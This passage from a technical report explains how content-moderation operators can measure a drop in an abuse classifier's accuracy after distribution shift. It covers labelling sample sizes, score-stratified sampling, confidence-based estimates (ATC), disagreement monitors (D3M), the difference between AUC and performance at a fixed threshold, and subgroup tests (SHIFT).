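Unlabelled posts can be used to estimate P(x) but not P(y | x). Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even with perfect knowledge of the development data and the new texts, one can calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new texts only by making assumptions that determine the new P(y | x).

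The classifier from the start of this report shows how much the assumption matters. It flagged 12.5% of comments, and 64% of its flags were right. Suppose it now flags 20% of comments. Under label shift, its true and false positive rates stay the same. In a simple covariate shift, the site receives more comments of the kind the classifier flags, but the same share of those comments is abusive.

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
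|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 14.6% |
| Precision | 80% | 64% |
| Recall | 80% | 87.5% |
| Error rate | 8.0% | 9.0% |

Both columns fit the same unlabelled data. Only labels can show which is right.

### How many posts to label

The obvious way to measure accuracy is to label a random sample of posts. This works well for precision, because moderators can sample from the flagged posts alone, and a sample of 400 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Measuring the false positive rate also takes fairly little labeling, since almost every randomly chosen post is harmless. Recall takes much more labeling because it requires finding abuse that the classifier missed.

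With n abusive posts in the sample, the 95% margin of error for a recall of r is:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √( r(1 − r) / n )

If measured recall is 50%, a sample of 100 abusive posts gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The smallest HateDay sample has 31 hateful tweets, which gives a margin of about 18 points, so the true recall could be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

| To find 100 | Share of all posts | Random posts to label |
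|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts, at 0.7% prevalence | 0.7% | 14,300 |
| Abusive posts, at 0.2% prevalence (Kenya) | 0.2% | 50,000 |
| Posts abusing a group that receives 5% of the abuse, at 0.7% prevalence | 0.035% | 286,000 |

If three people judged each of the 286,000 posts, at 100 posts an hour per person, the work would take more than 1,000 eight-hour person-days. It would have to be repeated for every group of this size, unless one sample served for all of them.

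The performance loss varies by place as well as by group. Tonneau and colleagues found that religious hate, mostly Islamophobia, made up 41% of the hate in their Indian sample. Since 1.7% of Indian tweets were hateful, about 14,300 random tweets would contain 100 examples of religious hate, whereas their 20,000 Kenyan tweets contained none.

Measuring a drop in performance takes more labels than measuring performance in a single period, because both the old and the new figures are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, an operator would need about 290 abusive posts from each period. If 0.7% of posts are abusive, the operator would have to label about 41,000 random posts from before the change and as many from after it.

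The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, but does not define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue that platforms should report precision and recall, because otherwise they could choose whichever measure made them look best. To illustrate, the researchers built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million Civil Comments posts. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

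A platform knows how many posts it flagged, so it can calculate recall by estimating the share of abusive posts among those it did not flag. For the keyword filter, this share was 4.1%. Estimating it to within a fifth of its value would put recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. By the usual sample-size formula, this would require labeling about 2,250 randomly chosen unflagged posts. If only one unflagged post in 1,000 were abusive, which Wei and colleagues consider more typical, the same relative precision would require labeling about 96,000.

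### Sampling by score

Operators can reduce the cost with the method that Wu and Resnick suggest for estimating prevalence, which samples posts from across the score range and weights the results. Writing W_b for the share of all posts that fall in score band b:

estimated prevalence = Σ_b W_b × (abusive share of the labelled posts in band b)

The estimate is unbiased even if the scores are poor or unfair to some groups. Bad scores only make it less precise.

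Wei and colleagues tested ways of doing this on the comments their keyword filter had missed. The best needed about half as many labels as random sampling, and the worst needed no fewer. They recommend dividing the posts into bands of equal size, labeling a small pilot sample from each, and using most of the remaining labels in bands where the pilot results were mixed, because a band that is almost all harmless needs few labels for its size. To avoid neglecting a band where the pilot found no abuse, they add two imaginary posts, one abusive and one harmless, to each band's results.

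The savings can be larger with a good classifier. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation for a classifier with 95% recall. Drawing 60 texts from each of ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014.

One can also sample some posts within each band more often and then give them less weight in the estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combined the two techniques in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* to estimate error rates on tables and images. With 100 labels, the combination was about nine times as efficient as random sampling on handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong only 1% of the time. With 500 labels, it was 1.4 times as efficient on credit defaults, where errors were common. The gain shrinks or disappears if the scores predict errors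 poorly. In one breast-cancer test, sampling uncertain cases more often, without bands, did slightly worse than random sampling.

Planning the sample is also circular, because the best way to sample for an estimate of F1 depends on the F1 being estimated (*Low-Shot Validation*, 2021). Operators have to use the classifier's scores as a guide, and these are often badly calibrated for rare categories.

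### The abuse that scores lowest

Sampling by score works least well for abuse to which the classifier gives very low scores. Suppose a site has a million posts, of which 0.7% are abusive, and flags everything that scores above 0.5. Moderators label 1,000 posts from each of three score bands.

| Score | Posts | Abusive posts | Expected in the sample | Posts that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
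| Above 0.5 | 10,000 | 3,400 | 340 | 10 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 90,000 | 1,800 | 20 | 90 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1,800 | 2 | 900 |

The true recall is 3,400/7,000, or 49%. But if the moderators find no abuse in the lowest band, which has a 14% chance of happening, they will estimate recall at about 65%. If they find four abusive posts there, they will estimate it at 39%.

The margin of error is about 18 points, only slightly smaller than the 21 points from 3,000 random posts. Dividing the labels in the best way would reduce it to 14 points, but 70% of them would go to the lowest band, where moderators would read hundreds of harmless posts for each abusive one.

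*Agile Modeling* (2023), which describes a tool for building image classifiers, rejects weighting for this reason and samples evenly across score bands. Omitting the weights can be adequate for comparing classifiers on one set of images, but it would badly distort an estimate of recall on a platform. In the example, 340 of the 362 abusive posts in the sample scored above 0.5, so the unweighted recall would be 94%.

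The problem is worse for a group whose abuse the classifier rarely recognises. Suppose 350 of the abusive posts target one group, and only 35 of them score above 0.5, so the classifier's recall for this group is 10%. Another 35 fall in the middle band and 280 in the lowest. The sample will probably include three or four of the 35 flagged posts, but there is about a 50% chance that it will include none of the 315 missed ones. In that case, the moderators would estimate the group's recall at 100%.

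Operators can reduce this risk by using something other than the classifier under test to choose posts. Wei and colleagues formed their bands with a separately trained RoBERTa model instead of the keyword filter. User reports can also reveal missed abuse, but they aren't a random sample, so they can't be used on their own to estimate recall.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy on new texts without labelling any of them. The one that Garg and colleagues propose, average thresholded confidence (ATC), assumes that the link between a classifier's confidence and its errors carries over to the new data. For a classifier that returns one abuse score, confidence is the score or one minus the score, whichever is larger. The method has four steps:

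1. Run the classifier on held-out development texts and calculate its error rate from their labels.
2. Find the confidence level t for which the share of texts below t equals that error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled deployment texts.
4. Use the share of those texts with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

In symbols, with c(x) for the confidence:

P_dev(c(x) < t) = error rate in development

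estimated error rate in deployment = P_dep(c(x) < t)

For example, suppose a classifier is wrong on 800 of 10,000 held-out texts, and 800 of the 10,000 have a confidence below 0.71. If 13% of new posts fall below 0.71, the estimated error rate has risen from 8% to 13%. The two totals have to match, but the low-confidence texts need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong.

Garg and colleagues compared ATC with four other methods on images and text. On Amazon product reviews, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points. On CivilComments they were off by about 7 points, while the other methods were off by about 11 or more. A 7-point gap between estimated and actual accuracy is still nearly as large as the 7.8% error rate that Koh and colleagues found for the same type of model on this dataset.

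ATC did worst when familiar classes contained unfamiliar members, such as a dog breed missing from the training photos. Across four image datasets, one version's estimates were off by an average of 7 to 18 points in such cases, compared with 4 to 10 points when the kinds of object were familiar. New targets and new forms of abuse are also unfamiliar members of a familiar class.

ATC can estimate accuracy correctly when a classifier relies on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple model with two features, one that determines the label and one that only helps predict it. As the second feature predicts the label less reliably, ATC correctly tracks the fall in accuracy. But the proof requires the first feature to keep the same distribution within each class. If the clearest examples disappear from the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

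For abuse detection, confident mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose a new coded insult scores 0.02. The classifier's confidence that it is harmless is 0.98, so ATC counts the decision as correct. If such insults spread, the true error rate rises, but ATC's estimate of it may fall.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure of missed abuse. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a classifier that went from catching all abuse to catching none would lose only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, a tenth of ATC's typical error on CivilComments.

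### Looking for disagreement between classifiers

Another approach is to compare several classifiers that all fit the development data well. If they disagree about a post, at least one must be wrong. If they disagree more often on new posts than on old ones, there is reason to suspect that accuracy has fallen.

Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It generates alternative predictions from a single model, which avoids retraining and means that the operator need not keep the training data. It works in three stages:

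1. **Train.** Give the model a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each input. The average of these gives the model's normal prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw many batches of familiar, held-out examples. For each batch, generate K alternative sets of predictions and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the normal predictions.
3. **Deploy.** Do the same for a batch of new, unlabelled examples. Raise an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds, say, 90% of those recorded in the second stage.

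For a batch of m examples, with ȳ_i as the normal prediction for example i and ŷ_i^(k) as the prediction in alternative set k, the monitor calculates:

φ = max over k of (1/m) × (number of examples where ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i)

Suppose 90% of the familiar batches have a φ below 12%. A new batch with a φ of 19% would set off the alarm.

The table shows how often D3M and some alternatives detected changes known to reduce accuracy, using batches of 50 examples and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The changes were different hospitals for the heart-disease records and tissue images, and a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 for the photos. Detectron also measures disagreement, but it trains new models during monitoring.

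| Monitor | Heart disease | Photos | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Test on the classifier's scores | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |

Both disagreement monitors beat the two drift tests in the table. D3M's results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. The researchers did not test D3M on text.

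The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same, so it does not cover a change of rules. The monitor also fails if classifiers that fit the development data disagree as much about familiar examples as about new ones. Nguyen and colleagues show that it then detects harmful shifts about as rarely as it raises false alarms. Training a more accurate classifier makes this failure less likely.

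Their proof that greater disagreement means more errors has a gap. It requires disagreement between two classifiers to rise by at least twice the upper limit on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between how often any set of inputs occurs in the old and new data. But the inputs on which the classifiers disagree are one such set, so disagreement cannot rise by more than that distance. The condition therefore cannot be met when the data have shifted, and only the experiments support treating an alarm as a sign of lost accuracy.

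Classifiers can also all make the same mistake, such as treating a coded insult as harmless, which leaves no disagreement to detect. This is a particular risk with D3M because its alternative classifiers differ only in the final layer, and the researchers acknowledge that these classifiers mostly agree. Disagreement is also harder to notice when abuse is rare, since even complete disagreement about 0.7% of posts would raise the overall disagreement rate by only 0.7 percentage points.

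### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

An operator who has labels can also be falsely reassured by calculating the wrong measure. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two harmless posts score 0.1 and 0.2, and two abusive ones score 0.8 and 0.9. After a shift, similar harmless posts score 0.6 and 0.7, and similar abusive ones score 0.95 and 0.99. The AUC is 1 both times, but a site with a threshold of 0.5 now flags both harmless posts.

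Like abuse classifiers, programs that detect machine-written text return a score and have to avoid false accusations. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a RoBERTa detector on nine kinds of text, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, then tested it on a tenth kind. They repeated this with each of the ten kinds as the test set.

| | Familiar kinds of text | Unfamiliar kinds of text |
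|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| Machine-written texts caught, with 1% of human texts wrongly flagged | 80.1% | 58.8% |

On the unfamiliar kinds of text, the detector still had a high AUC of 0.934, but at a fixed threshold of 0.95 it would have wrongly flagged 60.4% of human-written texts as machine-written. On familiar kinds, its average recall for the two classes was 89.2%, so its false positive rate was at most about 22%.

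The detector's scores for human texts had shifted towards 1, but the AUC could stay high because most machine-written texts scored even closer to 1. The published figures imply that only about 60 of the 5,000 machine-written texts scored 0.05 or less.

The second row of the table understates how much performance a live site would lose, because it uses a new threshold for each test, chosen so that 1% of human texts are wrongly flagged. A site would have to label some new texts to find that threshold. The row therefore measures how much worse the classifier ranks texts at the top of its scale, while the 60.4% figure shows the result of leaving the threshold unchanged.

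A detector can have a high AUC and still catch few of its targets at a low false positive rate. When Shen and colleagues trained a detector on one public benchmark and tested it on another, its AUC was 0.920, but it caught only 4.2% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%. AUC averages performance over all thresholds, most of which would wrongly flag too many people to be usable.

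Resetting an abuse classifier's threshold takes relatively few labels. A random sample of 1,000 posts would contain about 993 harmless ones, and a threshold near the tenth-highest harmless score would wrongly flag roughly 1% of harmless posts. The operator should then check each group's false positive rate separately, since one group's scores may have risen more than another's.

### Finding which groups lost accuracy, and why

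Once labelled data show that a classifier's performance has dropped, the operator needs to know whose posts are affected and whether the remedy is more text or new labels. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, propose a set of tests for this called SHIFT. The tests require labelled examples from both the old and the new data, but the operator doesn't have to specify groups in advance because the tests search for the affected subgroup.

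Let e_dev(x) and e_dep(x) be the classifier's average error on texts like x in the old and new data, and write E for an average over the texts in subgroup A. The change in the subgroup's error rate has two parts:

covariate part = E_dep[e_dev(x) | A] − E_dev[e_dev(x) | A]

outcome part = E_dep[e_dep(x) − e_dev(x) | A]

The covariate part is the change that the new mix of texts would cause at the old error rates. The outcome part comes from changes in the correct labels. Singh and colleagues call these changes outcome shift, and this report calls them concept shift.

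Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of a group's casual posts and 20% of its political ones. If 80% of the group's posts are casual, its overall error rate is 8%. If the casual share falls to 40% and the classifier is still wrong equally often on each type of post, the overall rate rises to 14%. If the actual rate is 17%, then 6 points of the 9-point increase come from the change in the mix of posts (the covariate part) and 3 from changes in the error rates within each type (the outcome part). Collecting more political posts for training might fix the covariate part, but the outcome part requires new labels.

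The operator first chooses the smallest subgroup to consider and the largest acceptable loss of performance. SHIFT uses half the data to model the errors and find the subgroup that seems to have lost most, then uses the other half to test whether that subgroup's loss exceeds the limit. Without this split, SHIFT would often flag a subgroup that had done badly by chance. It tests each part of the loss separately.

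In simulations where only a small subgroup changed, SHIFT detected the covariate shift in 94% of runs and the outcome shift in 56%. MMD detected them in 46% and 6% of runs. The researchers recommend at least 100 examples in the smallest subgroup, but a random sample would include fewer than that for many minorities.

In one example, a model's accuracy at predicting hospital readmissions fell by 6.1% when it moved from one hospital to another. SHIFT traced much of the drop to the number of emergency visits, which was recorded differently in the two hospitals' data. After the researchers corrected this variable, the covariate test no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup.

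SHIFT was also applied to a toxicity classifier on CivilComments, to compare comments that mention women with all other comments rather than to measure change over time. Accuracy was 1.3% lower on comments that mention women. The tests looked for any subgroup that made up at least 5% of the comments and had accuracy more than 5% lower.

| Possible cause | p-value |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.00 |
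| Outcome shift | 0.83 |

Although the average difference was small, there was strong evidence that a different mix of comments had caused a larger loss, of this size, in some subgroup. There was no evidence that different labels for similar comments had caused such a loss. In the affected subgroup, comments that mention women were more often about politics, society, race and identity.

The high p-value does not rule out outcome shift. Changes that lowered a subgroup's accuracy by less than 5%, or that affected fewer than 5% of comments, would not count. The same process also labeled both sets of comments, so the comparison would not reveal any errors that annotators made in the same way whether or not a comment mentioned women.

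The split between causes is also less certain for text than for the hospital records. To calculate the covariate part, SHIFT must predict the classifier's error rate on comments that mention women, using only comments that do not. It compares comments by their embeddings, so if the embeddings clearly encode whether a comment mentions women, few comments in one set will closely match any in the other. Comparing the same group's comments before and after a change would usually give closer matches.
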